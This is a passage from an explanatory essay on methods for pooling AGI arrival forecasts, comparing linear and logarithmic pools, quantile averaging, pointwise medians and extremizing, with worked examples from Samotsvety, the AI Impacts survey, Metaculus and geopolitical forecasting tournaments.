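| A and B | 44.5% | C: 10% | 27.2% | 33.0% |
| A and C | 29.0% | B: 30% | 29.5% | 29.3% |
| B and C | 17.9% | A: 60% | 39.0% | 31.9% |

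The results span almost 12 percentage points with equal weight per theory and about four with equal weight per source. The plain linear pool (33.3%) and the plain geometric mean of odds (29.3%) also differ by four points. Most of the difference therefore comes from whether a theory gets more weight when more sources hold it. If the weights are meant to be the probabilities that the theories are right, extra sources shouldn't automatically add weight, because a second forecaster who adopts a theory doesn't make it twice as likely to be true.

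## Averaging medians, quantiles or whole distributions

Linear and logarithmic pools need every source's probability for every period, but AGI forecasters often publish only a median. The obvious way to combine medians is to average them. The medians for A, B and C fall 3.3, 9 and 24 years after the end of 2026. Their mean is 12.1 years, or February 2039, and their median is 9 years, or the end of 2035. The linear pool of the full distributions reaches 50% after 9.6 years, in July 2036.

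The mean of the medians is so late because of C. If C moved some of its probability for the years after 2040 later, so that its median became 2080 instead of 2050, the mean of the medians would move ten years later, but the median of the medians and the linear pool's median would not change. Galton preferred the "middlemost" guess at the weight of the ox, but Wang and colleagues find little consensus on whether the mean or the median of point forecasts is more accurate.

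The three medians only set limits on the probability of AGI by the end of 2030, which the ministry asked about. A's median falls before that date, so A's probability is at least 50%, while B's and C's are at most 50%. The linear pool's probability could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 67%, a range that includes the ministry's 20% threshold. Pooling the full distributions but publishing only the pooled median doesn't solve this problem. For example, the Metaculus median of September 2032 is consistent with any probability of AGI by the end of 2030 between 0% and 50%.

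*Metaculus and medians* similarly criticizes the headline figure for a 2022 question on monkeypox infections. That figure was the pooled median, about 248,000, which the post argues is at least four times too low because it hides the chance of a far larger outbreak. Reporting the expected value would fix this for infections, but AGI has no expected arrival date if it might never arrive. For AGI, it is better to publish the probabilities for a few dates along with the median.

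### Averaging dates at every level

*Quantile averaging* extends the mean of the medians to every probability level. If Q_i(p) is the date at which source i's cumulative probability reaches p, the combined date is

$$Q(p)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(p).$$

Averaging quantiles means averaging the curves horizontally on a chart with dates along the bottom, whereas the linear pool averages them vertically. The table uses equal weights and gives results in years after the end of 2026.

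| Probability level | A | B | C | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 9 | 24 | 12.1 |
| 65% | 6 | 12.8 | 34 | 17.6 |
| 75% | 10 | 19 | no date | no date |

The averaged curve rises by five percentage points a year at first and reaches exactly 20% at the end of 2030. The ministry buys only if the probability is above 20%, so it doesn't buy, although it would with either the linear or the logarithmic pool.

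The results differ because the two methods average the slopes of the curves differently. A adds 15 percentage points a year, B adds 7.5 and C adds 2.5. Averaging vertically gives the ordinary mean, 8.3 points a year. Averaging horizontally means averaging the time each source takes to add a point, which gives the harmonic mean, 5 points a year. C dominates the average time because it takes four years to add 10 points. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* states the general rule that the density of a quantile average is the harmonic mean of the sources' densities at their matching quantiles.

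Averaging dates makes sense if the sources agree on the shape of the distribution but each places it a little too early or too late, because averaging cancels some of these errors. It makes less sense if the forecasts rest on rival theories of which exactly one is right, because the law of total probability then requires the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities.

### Why quantile averages are sharper

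Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler show in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give distributions with the same mean, but the quantile average always has the lower variance.

One way to see this is to change the lottery behind the linear pool. Instead of drawing a source at random, draw a random probability level, look up the date that every source gives for that level, and average the dates. The mean of the result is the weighted average of the sources' means, as in the linear pool. The standard deviation of a weighted sum can't exceed the weighted sum of the standard deviations, so

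$$\sigma_{\text{quantile}}\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\sigma_i\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2}\;\le\;\sigma_{\text{linear}}.$$

The last step holds because the linear pool's variance also includes the differences between the sources' means, which the quantile average leaves out. If the probability of "later or never" is again spread over 2061–2100, the quantile average of A, B and C has a standard deviation of at most 16.8 years, compared with 19 for the linear pool.

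Quantile averages and logarithmic pools are both narrower than linear pools, but they can centre the combined distribution on quite different years. For example, one source might give a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of three years, and another a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of nine.

| Equal weights | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2040 | 12 years |
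| Quantile average | 2040 | 6 years |
| Logarithmic pool | 2032 | 4 years |

The logarithmic pool falls much closer to the more confident source's forecast than to the other's, while the quantile average falls midway between them. An analyst who suspects that the confident source is overconfident might prefer the quantile average, but it puts most of its probability between 2034 and 2046, where neither source put much.

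A narrower distribution is an improvement only if the linear pool is too wide or the new shape fits better. The evidence on whether quantile averages are more accurate is mixed. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* reports that they scored better on economic forecasts, while *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reports that they had worse statistical accuracy across 49 expert studies.

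### Levels that a source never reaches

C's curve stops at 65% at the end of 2060, so the quantile average has no 75% or 90% date. If C's remaining 35% all means "never", its 75% date is infinitely late, and so is the average 75% date, however small C's weight. Averaging dates can therefore let one source override all the others, as a logarithmic pool does when one source assigns a probability of zero.

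An analyst could assign dates to the missing probability, but the average 75% date would then depend on an invented end date. Spreading "later or never" over 2061–2100 gives an average 75% date of October 2051, while spreading it over 2061–2200 gives April 2061. The linear pool's 75% date is August 2052 in both cases, because the pool reaches 75% before the undated period begins.

A more defensible method separates whether AGI arrives by 2060 from when it arrives if it does. The sources put the probability of arrival by 2060 at 95%, 90% and 65%, which average to 83.3%. Averaging their dates conditional on arrival by 2060 gives a curve that reaches 27.1% at the end of 2030. Multiplying the two gives 22.6%, so the ministry now buys the safeguard. This method was meant to fix the far end of the timeline, but it also changed a decision about the next four years because rescaling C's curve made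 its early dates earlier.

### The pointwise median

The *pointwise median* takes the median of the sources' cumulative probabilities at each date. A's curve is the highest of the three at every date and C's is the lowest, so the pointwise median is B's forecast.

| Rule, equal weights | AGI by end 2030 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 33.3% | July 2036 |
| Logarithmic pool over the four periods | 30.6% | September 2036 |
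| Pointwise median | 30% | End of 2035 |
| Quantile averaging | 20% | February 2039 |

If C lowered its probability for 2030 from 10% to 0.01%, the pointwise median would stay at 30%, whereas the logarithmic pool would fall to 4%. Using the median therefore protects the combined forecast from careless answers, but it can also exclude real information. If A learned that a company had nearly finished building AGI and raised its forecast to 99%, the median would still be 30%.

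With an odd number of sources, taking the median probability at each date (vertically) gives the same distribution as taking the median date at each probability (horizontally). The median probability at a date is at least p exactly when more than half of the sources give a probability of at least p by then. This is also the condition for the median of their dates for p to be no later than that date. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem and asked readers for a proof or a counterexample. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves it "under certain conditions".

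With an even number of sources, the vertical and horizontal versions can give different results, because the usual convention is to average the two middle values. With only A and C, the vertical version reaches 50% at the end of 2036 and the horizontal version in August 2040. In a survey of 1,714 people, the two middle answers are usually too close for this to matter.

*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* also finds that the pointwise median is better calibrated than the linear pool when experts are independent and well calibrated. Averaging calibrated forecasts produces an underconfident forecast, and using the median addresses this. But independence is a strong assumption for people forecasting the same technology.

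### Eight forecasters in January 2023

Samotsvety published its members' individual answers from a meeting on 21 January 2023, so each rule can be applied to real forecasts. The group says its track record comes mostly from geopolitical and technological questions that resolve within a year.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 | None |
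| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 | None |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 2250 |

Combining each of the probability columns gives the following.

| Rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 30.5% | 62.5% | 80.8% |
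| Geometric mean of odds | 30.0% | 63.0% | 82.5% |
| Pointwise median | 30.5% | 65.0% | 80.0% |

The rules never differ by more than 2.5 percentage points, even though F6's probability for 2030 is twice F8's. All the probabilities for 2030 lie between 20% and 40%, where log odds are close to a straight-line function of probability, so averaging log odds gives nearly the same result as averaging probabilities. The choice of rule matters much more when some forecasters say 1% and others say 60%.

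The dates depend more on the method. The mean of the 50% years is 2041, three years later than their median of 2038, because F8 and F9 pull the mean later. Drawing straight lines between each person's stated points and averaging the probabilities gives a pooled median of 2040 or 2041.

The 90% years are harder to combine because two of the eight forecasters, F1 and F6, have none. Both think a catastrophe might prevent AGI, and they put the chance that it ever arrives at between 80% and 90%. They also gave the two highest probabilities for 2030, so neither is simply an optimist or a pessimist. Samotsvety's published mean for the 90% year, 2164, matches the average of the other six answers, so it leaves out F1 and F6, whose answers would have made it infinite. A median can include them because "never" comes after every date, and for all eight forecasters it is 2225.

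Samotsvety also lists a "95% CI" of 2008 to 2320 for this column. The group calculated it as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which assumes a symmetrical spread. The answers are lopsided, so the range begins 15 years before anyone made a forecast.

Fitting curves to the answers had a larger effect than any of the pooling rules. With Atkinson's gamma curves, the geometric mean of odds was 89% by 2100, compared with 82.5% from the stated probabilities. This is probably because a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent F1's and F6's belief that AGI may never arrive.

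### From three answers to a curve

The AI Impacts survey can't avoid curve fitting, because without full curves its fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers have no common dates or levels to average. Grace and colleagues fitted each respondent's three answers with a gamma distribution, whose density t years after the survey is

$$f(t)=\frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}.$$

The parameter k sets the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. For each respondent, Grace and colleagues chose the k and θ that minimised the sum of squared differences between the three stated probabilities and the curve's cumulative probabilities. They then averaged all the fitted curves at each date.

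A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. The mismatch is small for someone who gives the median answers to the HLMI question: a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 that passes through 50% at 20 years reaches 10% after 4.9 years and 90% after 53. But suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 200, perhaps because they think AI will either succeed soon or stall for a long time. The gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after only 35 years.

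When the curve can't match all three answers, Adamczewski finds, the squared-error criterion tends to fit two of them well and ignore the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error treats that as about as bad as turning a 50% answer into 60%. Adamczewski prefers the log loss,

$$-\sum_j\big[p_j\ln \hat p_j+(1-p_j)\ln(1-\hat p_j)\big],$$

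where p_j is a stated probability and p̂_j is the curve's. By this measure, after subtracting the loss that even a perfect fit would have, the error in the tail is about 26 times as bad as the one in the middle. He estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

Yet switching to the log loss hardly changes the combined curve. Replacing the gamma with "flexible" curves that pass through all three points also makes little difference, possibly because most of the original fits were acceptable. The alternatives also eventually reach 100%, so this comparison doesn't test that assumption, which is the one that probably mattered for Samotsvety.

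### Why the survey averages probabilities

Nobody averages the dates because a few enormous numbers can dominate the mean. In the survey, the mean number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, compared with a median of 20. For FAOL, the mean was about 784,000 and the median was 70. Averaging probabilities limits this effect, since one person's answer can move a mean of 1,714 probabilities by at most 0.06 percentage points.

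The geometric mean of odds fails too, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come too close to those values for a computer to distinguish. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme probabilities with less extreme ones, but to match the ordinary average he had to replace everything below roughly 10% and above roughly 90%. He points out that it would be odd to call such answers too extreme to trust when the survey asked half of its respondents for dates at exactly those levels.

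That leaves the ordinary average and the pointwise median. For his merged HLMI and FAOL forecast, Adamczewski used the median and the flexible curves.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, pointwise median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

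(The FAOL median in Adamczewski's table is 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

Adamczewski rates the numerical effect of switching to the median as high and that of the flexible curves as minimal, but he gives years only for all the changes together. The last column partly separates their effects. A linear pool of the HLMI and FAOL curves would have to reach 80% between 2110 and 2843, but Adamczewski's curve reaches it in 2103. Combining the two questions therefore can't explain the earlier date, and the flexible curves barely matter, so the earlier date must come mostly from switching to the median.

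The median narrows the distribution because it doesn't depend on how far the minority's answers are from the majority's. At early dates, most respondents give FAOL a very low probability and a minority gives it a high one, which raises the mean but not the median. At late dates the pattern reverses. In between, around 2080 to 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and 100%. Suppose 51 of 100 people give an event 0% and the other 49 give it 100%. The median is 0% and the mean is 49%. If two people switch from 0% to 100%, the median jumps to 100% and the mean rises to 51%. A steep median curve may therefore show only that the majority has moved from low probabilities to high ones, even if few individuals have a narrow distribution.

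Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because the vertical and horizontal versions agree. He is much more confident about showing the spread of individual answers. In his combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%, and automation by 2103 between 25% and 100%. The narrow band around the published HLMI curve is a confidence interval for the average, not the spread of answers. Grace and colleagues explain that the band became thinner in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because researchers had come to agree.

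AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds of the survey. The code lets the user choose between the mean and the median, so anyone comparing the latest round's 2042 date for HLMI with the earlier 2047 date should check that both use the same one.

### How Metaculus combines date forecasts

On a date question, a Metaculus forecaster draws a distribution by placing one or more bell-shaped curves on the timeline and giving each a weight. If the question has an open upper bound, the forecaster can also assign probability to everything after the last date shown.

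To form the community forecast, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and gives newer forecasts more weight. According to its FAQ, on a question with n forecasters, about √n of them have to make or update a forecast to change the result substantially. For the 1,800 or so people forecasting general AI, that is about 42. Users of the site describe the weight of the kth-oldest forecast as proportional to e^√k, which fits this rule of thumb. With that formula, the newest 100 of 1,800 forecasts would have about 70% of the total weight, so the current date depends mostly on far fewer people than the size of the crowd suggests.

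Forecasts expire by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless forecasters reaffirm them, but that can be several years on a question that stays open for decades.

For yes-or-no questions, the combined forecast is a weighted median. In the FAQ's example, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% produce a community prediction of 60%, whereas a simple average would give 53%. According to the FAQ, medians for a group of mutually exclusive outcomes don't have to add up to 100%.

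The rule for date questions is less clear. The FAQ describes the community prediction in general as a recency-weighted median and gives no separate formula for dates. But its explanation of question groups mentions "a median or a weighted aggregate", which suggests that some question types use a weighted average instead. If date questions use a weighted average, the community curve is a linear pool, and a few people with very late forecasts can stretch its tail. If date questions use the pointwise median, those people have little effect on the tail as long as they are a minority. For A, B and C with equal weights, the linear pool gives a 16.7% chance of "later or never" and the pointwise median gives 10%.

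## Extremizing a pooled forecast

On a yes-or-no question, averaging probabilities, averaging log odds and taking the median all give a result between the lowest and the highest forecast. That is why the pool of the two analysts who each saw one clue stayed at 70% when both clues were favourable, although 90% of those events happened. *Extremizing* moves a pooled probability P further from a reference point, usually 50%. The standard way is to multiply the pooled log odds by a factor a greater than one:

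$$\ln\frac{P'}{1-P'}=a\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad P'=\frac{P^a}{P^a+(1-P)^a}.$$

With an extremizing factor of a = 2.59, the analysts' pooled forecasts of 70%, 50% and 30% become 90%, 50% and 10%, the actual frequencies. But nobody could have found that factor without knowing the frequencies. If both analysts had seen the same clue, 70% would have been right, and any factor above 1 would have made the pool worse.

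### Noise and hedging

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why an average of many forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. One reason is that random errors pull the mean towards the middle. A forecaster who ought to say 99% can err upwards by less than one percentage point but downwards by far more. The noise model discussed earlier, in which forecasts averaged 17% when the right answer was 10%, has this problem, and an extremizing factor of about 1.4 would correct it. The median avoids the problem because errors in either direction are equally likely, and the mean of the log odds arguably avoids it too.

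The other reason is that forecasters hedge. Someone with one strong piece of evidence may suspect that the evidence she hasn't seen points the other way, so she reports a less extreme probability. This can improve her calibration. But other forecasters have some of the evidence she is missing, so the group has less reason to hedge than any of its members. In the model of Baron and colleagues, hedging multiplies each forecaster's log odds by a constant c below one, and multiplying by 1/c reverses this. The correction applies to the median and the mean log odds as well as to the mean probability.

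They estimated the factors from 80 resolved questions in a forecasting study with almost 2,000 participants. The questions were about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The table shows the factors that minimised the Brier score.

| Forecasters' self-rated expertise | Factor for the mean | Factor for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 2.43 | 1.78 |
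| Lower | 3.08 | 2.34 |

The median needs less extremizing because it only has to correct for hedging. The self-described experts need less than the others, presumably because they think they are missing less information. If the model is right, a factor of 1.78 means they reported a little over half of the log odds that the group's combined information justified. These factors come from questions that stayed open for 56 days on average. The same team later found cases where the best factor was below one.

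Forecasters also hedge against things that nobody knows yet, and pooling can't supply that information. Baron and colleagues call this irreducible uncertainty and expect questions with more of it to need less extremizing. A forecast of AGI by 2040 probably involves a lot of it, since no group of people in 2026 knows which wars, laws or discoveries the 2030s will bring. They suggest asking forecasters how likely they would be to get the answer right with all the available information. A survey of AI researchers could include that question, although the answers would probably be noisier than ordinary forecasts.

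### Moving away from the prior

The model assumes, often wrongly, that people who lack information retreat towards 50%. In an example from Neyman, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to come up positive for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. Two doctors run separate tests on the same patient, both get a positive result and both report 1%. If the tests are independent, the right answer is about 9%. Averaging the log odds gives 1%, and doubling that average gives 0.01%, which is below the 0.1% probability before any test.

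The remedy is to measure the distance from the prior. If ℓ_0 is the prior log odds and ℓ̄ is the average of the sources' log odds, the extremized log odds are

$$\ell'=\ell_0+a\,(\ell_{\text{avg}}-\ell_0),\qquad \ell_{\text{avg}}=\bar\ell .$$

With a prior of 0.1% and a factor of two, this gives the doctors' patient a probability of 9%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues define extremizing this way in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017). In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, they count a 40% forecast of rain as more extreme than a 30% one because it is further from 10%, even though it is closer to 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) also move a weighted average away from the marginal mean, which is the expected outcome before any forecaster's information is considered.

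The prior matters because every forecast contains it, so averaging k forecasts dilutes only the forecasters' own evidence. Setting a equal to k restores that evidence and gives the earlier formula for adding independent evidence.

A factor of k is too large if the forecasters' information overlaps. For k interchangeable experts whose information has correlation ρ, the model of Lichtendahl and colleagues gives the experts' forecasts a total weight of

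$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

on a scale that resembles log odds. For three experts the total is 3 if ρ is zero, 1.5 if it is 0.5 and about 1.07 if it is 0.9. They also show that shared information can make it right to move the average back towards the base rate.

### A factor for the worst case

An analyst seldom knows ρ, so Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a factor that works acceptably however the experts' information overlaps, within limits. In their model, each expert reports the expected value of a number given what that expert knows. The analyst knows the reports and the prior but not how the experts' evidence is related. Neyman and Roughgarden compare the combined forecast with that of someone who knows everything the experts know. The score is the share of that person's reduction in squared error, relative to the prior, that the combined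 forecast achieves.

No formula for pooling forecasts can guarantee anything without some restriction on the experts' evidence. Suppose two experts each see one random bit, and an event happens only if the bits differ. Both always forecast 50%, although together they know the answer. A condition called *projective substitutes* rules this out. Roughly, it requires that an expert's information be worth less the more the others already know. More precisely, if any two groups of experts both learn what one further expert knows, the first group must be able to predict the second group's forecast at least as well as before.

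A simplified case shows why the extremizing factor stays small even with many experts. Suppose k experts either all have the same evidence or each hold an independent part of the answer, and the analyst can't tell which. Their average is the right distance from the prior if the evidence is the same, but only 1/k of that distance if the parts are independent. Multiplying the average's distance from the prior by a factor a then overshoots by a − 1 times the right distance in the first case and falls short by 1 − a/k times the right distance in the second. The two errors are equal when a = 2k/(k+1), which is 1.5 for three experts and stays below 2 for any number of experts.

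The full result also allows for partial overlap. The factor works out at

$$a=\frac{3k}{2+\sqrt{3k^2-3k+1}},$$

which approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. The guarantees are the minimum shares of the possible improvement.

| Experts | Factor | Guarantee, random expert | Guarantee, plain average | Guarantee, extremized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
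| 3 | 1.42 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 1.58 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that an analyst who doesn't know the prior can't do much better than the plain average. With three experts, no method can guarantee more than 56%.

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions, because a probability is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. But it applies to averages of probabilities, and extremizing those directly can produce impossible values. With a prior of 50% and an average of 95%, a factor of 1.73 gives 128%. Multiplying log odds by 1.73 avoids this, but nobody has proved that the theorem's guarantee holds for log odds. The factor of 1.73 is a precaution for when the analyst doesn't know how the evidence overlaps, so an analyst with good reason to expect heavy overlap should choose a smaller factor.

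### The beta-transformed pool

Gneiting and Ranjan correct the linear pool with a curve that they fit to past outcomes. They first average the sources' cumulative probabilities, then apply the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, B_{α,β}:

$$G(t)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_i w_i F_i(t)\Big).$$

If α and β are both 1, G is the ordinary linear pool. Equal values above 1 leave a probability of 50% unchanged and push other probabilities away from it. Unequal values also shift the pool up or down. Since B always rises from 0 to 1, G is a valid distribution over dates.

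The weights and both parameters are chosen to maximise the logarithmic score on training data. For eight weather models forecasting the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, 500 days of data gave α = β = 1.47. For two models of daily stock returns, the parameters were only 1.10 and 1.08, so the correction was almost negligible. With α = β = 1.5, the linear pool of A, B and C changes from 33.3%, 63.3% and 83.3% to 29.2%, 66.8% and 89.0%. Multiplying the pool's log odds by about 1.27 has nearly the same effect, so even the correction for the weather models is much milder than multiplying the log odds by 1.73.

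Lichtendahl and colleagues object that this method, like the formula of Baron and colleagues, doesn't take the prior into account. Another alternative in Gneiting and Ranjan, the *spread-adjusted* pool, narrows each source's distribution around its own median before averaging, so it doesn't use 50% as a reference point. On their weather data, shrinking the distances from the median to 77% of their original size worked best. Doing the same to C would move its earliest possible date beyond 2030 and reduce its 10% for that year to zero.

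### The effect on arrival dates

Multiplying the log odds by 1.73 at each date changes the date-by-date geometric mean of odds for A, B and C as follows.

| | Before extremizing | After extremizing by 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by end 2030 | 29.3% | 17.9% |
| AGI by end 2040 | 65.8% | 75.6% |
| AGI by end 2060 | 87.2% | 96.5% |
| Later or never | 12.8% | 3.5% |
| Median | August 2036 | August 2036 |
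| Middle half of the probability | June 2030 to May 2049 | May 2032 to November 2040 |

The median does not change because its log odds are zero, and multiplying them by 1.73 leaves them at zero. Both tails shrink. On a yes-or-no question, extremizing increases confidence about whether an event will happen, but here it increases confidence about the date. The middle half of the distribution narrows from about 19 years to 8.5. That is almost as narrow as the middle half of A, the most confident of the three sources, whose median is six years earlier than the pooled median.

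Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 puts the probability for 2030 below the ministry's 20% threshold, so the ministry no longer buys the safeguard. But that factor is for a large number of experts. With the factor for three experts, 1.42, the probability is about 22% and the ministry buys the safeguard. The theorem treats each expert as having one set of evidence and doesn't specify whether a survey of 1,714 researchers counts as one expert or as 1,714, so an analyst would have to decide.

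The effect of extremizing also depends on how the possible arrival dates are divided. In the logarithmic pool over the four periods, extremizing means raising each period's pooled probability to the power 1.73 and rescaling. This raises the probability for the years up to 2030 from 30.6% to 33.3%, because 30.6% is above the reference point of 25%, an equal share for each of the four periods. In the date-by-date version, the reference point is 50%, so extremizing lowers the 29.3% probability.

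### Which base rate AGI could have

Using 50% as the prior for every date is odd, because it implies that AGI either has already arrived or never will, with equal chances. A more natural prior is a cumulative probability that rises with time, such as one based on a constant yearly chance of arrival from the end of 2026. The table extremizes the date-by-date pool away from several such priors by a factor of 1.73.

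| Reference point | By end 2030 | By end 2040 | By end 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (not extremized) | 29.3% | 65.8% | 87.2% |
| 50% at every date | 17.9% | 75.6% | 96.5% |
| 1% chance a year | 69.2% | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| 5% chance a year | 39.1% | 74.9% | 89.9% |
| 10% chance a year | 25.9% | 56.1% | 67.4% |

All four extremized rows use the same factor, but their probabilities for 2030 range from 18% to 69%. With a prior of 1% a year, all three sources give higher probabilities than the prior, so the formula treats them as evidence for early arrival and produces a probability higher than any of theirs. With a prior of 10% a year, the pooled probability is below the prior at every date in the table, so extremizing moves the forecast later.

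The formula can also give impossible forecasts. With a prior of 20% a year, it gives 25% by the end of 2040 and 10% by the end of 2060, but a cumulative probability cannot fall over time. The result falls because the prior rises too fast between the two dates for 1.73 times the pool to compensate. Anyone who extremizes away from a curve has to check that the result never falls.

AGI has never arrived, so we can't get a base rate by counting past arrivals, as meteorologists can by counting rainy days in Phoenix. A possible substitute is the 6% chance by 2030 from the semi-informative priors model in Epoch AI's review, which is based on past failures. Extremizing the pool's 29.3% away from 6% gives 62%. This would make sense if A, B and C had each started near 6% and then found largely separate evidence.

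But the model doesn't account for the public progress in AI that all forecasters in 2026 have seen. A better reference point is the probability a well-informed person would give from public evidence alone, because averaging dilutes only the sources' private evidence. If the ministry judged that public evidence supports a 30% chance by 2030, extremizing by 1.73 would move the pool only from 29.3% to 28.8%. The ministry would, however, need to make its own AGI forecast first.

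### Mild extremizing, none, or the reverse

A small extremizing factor is the easiest to defend. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in a model where forecasters hold different amounts of partial information, extremizing slightly is more likely to improve the pool than to harm it. Satopää (2014) cites the success of extremizing as evidence that probability forecasts behave more like interpretations of partial information than like random draws around the truth. If that holds for AGI forecasts, a factor of 1.2 might be reasonable. It would change the pool of A, B and C to 25.8%, 68.7% and 90.9%, and the ministry would still buy.

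The model's forecasters are calibrated, though, and the result concerns how often a small amount of extremizing helps, not how much. AGI forecasters also share much of their information, and researchers and insiders can see the platforms' forecasts. An insider who has seen an unreleased AI model has separate evidence, but extremizing the average of the insider's forecast and two public ones amplifies all three. Giving the insider more weight for the near term would address this more directly.

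No one can fit an extremizing factor for AGI forecasts yet, because no AGI date question has resolved. In the study of international events, the best values ranged from 1.78 to 3.08 depending on who was forecasting and how the team averaged the answers, and it is unclear which value, if any, carries over to AGI. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that the plain linear pool may be the best choice when training data are scarce, despite its theoretical faults. That is a good argument for leaving the factor at one for AGI unless someone can identify the separate evidence that extremizing is supposed to restore.

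If forecasters are overconfident, the factor should be below one. The two exaggerating analysts who saw the same clue forecast 90% for events that happened 70% of the time, so correcting their pool would require a factor of 0.39. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that the known biases in human judgement tend towards overconfidence and could reduce or reverse the effect of hedging. The 17-year gap between the survey's question formats suggests that AGI forecasters may well be overconfident too.

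A factor of 0.8 would change the date-by-date pool of A, B and C to 33.1%, 62.8% and 82.3%, almost the same as their linear pool of 33.3%, 63.3% and 83.3%. An analyst who averages log odds and then widens the result because the sources seem overconfident could therefore average the probabilities instead, without choosing a factor.

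## How the rules have scored on resolved questions

Whether averaging log odds or extremizing helps in practice depends on how forecasters behave, so theory can't settle it. Much of the evidence comes from one contest. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, funded five teams to find better ways of combining forecasts of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was the most successful. It recruited thousands of people to answer questions such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali before 10 April 2013.

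### Geopolitical tournaments

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Its formula takes the geometric mean of the odds and extremizes it by a single factor. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, an online review of the evidence, this formula had a better Brier score than the linear pool, the median, the plain logarithmic pool and the beta-transformed linear pool. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beat the linear pool and the median.

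The factor is much less certain. Satopää and colleagues fitted it to their data and put the value with the best Brier score between 1.16 and 3.92. For AGI by the end of 2030, extremizing the geometric mean of odds of A, B and C gives 26% with a factor of 1.16 and 3% with a factor of 3.92. The ministry buys its safeguard at 26% but not at 3%. *Aggregating forecasts* adds that the real forecasts weren't distributed as the model assumes, so the good score supports the formula more than the reasoning behind it.

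In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellers and colleagues (2012) found that moving forecasts away from 50% was the most helpful adjustment. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner (2014) tested whether to recalibrate forecasts before or after averaging them, and whether to average probabilities or log odds. The best of the simpler models recalibrated each forecast first and then averaged the log odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than a simple average's, and it did better on 86% of the questions. Allowing for differences between forecasters changed these figures only slightly, to 28.2% and 85%. The 26.7% improvement is the combined effect of recalibrating the forecasts and averaging log odds.

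The gains were smaller among the tournament's best forecasters. In the second year, 44 superforecasters predicted 123 events, with an average of 24 forecasts per event. The linear pool had a Brier score of 0.132, and averaging log odds gave 0.128. A formula that estimates the overlap in forecasters' information from their forecasts alone scored 0.123. Of the 123 events, 23 happened, so forecasting the 19% base rate every time would have scored 0.152. The average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, probably because the members know a lot and share what they know.

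The winning formulas may also have been lucky. Cross reports in *Robust forecast aggregation* that each of the five teams had at least ten algorithms in development, and that IARPA's contest ranked them on about 130 questions a year. With at least fifty algorithms and so few questions, the top score in any year was probably partly luck. A rule is more convincing if it also does well on other people's forecasts.

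### Resolved questions on Metaculus

A Metaculus user later ran such a test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, using the final forecasts on each. The typical question had 78 forecasters. Lower scores are better, and newer forecasts count more in the weighted columns.

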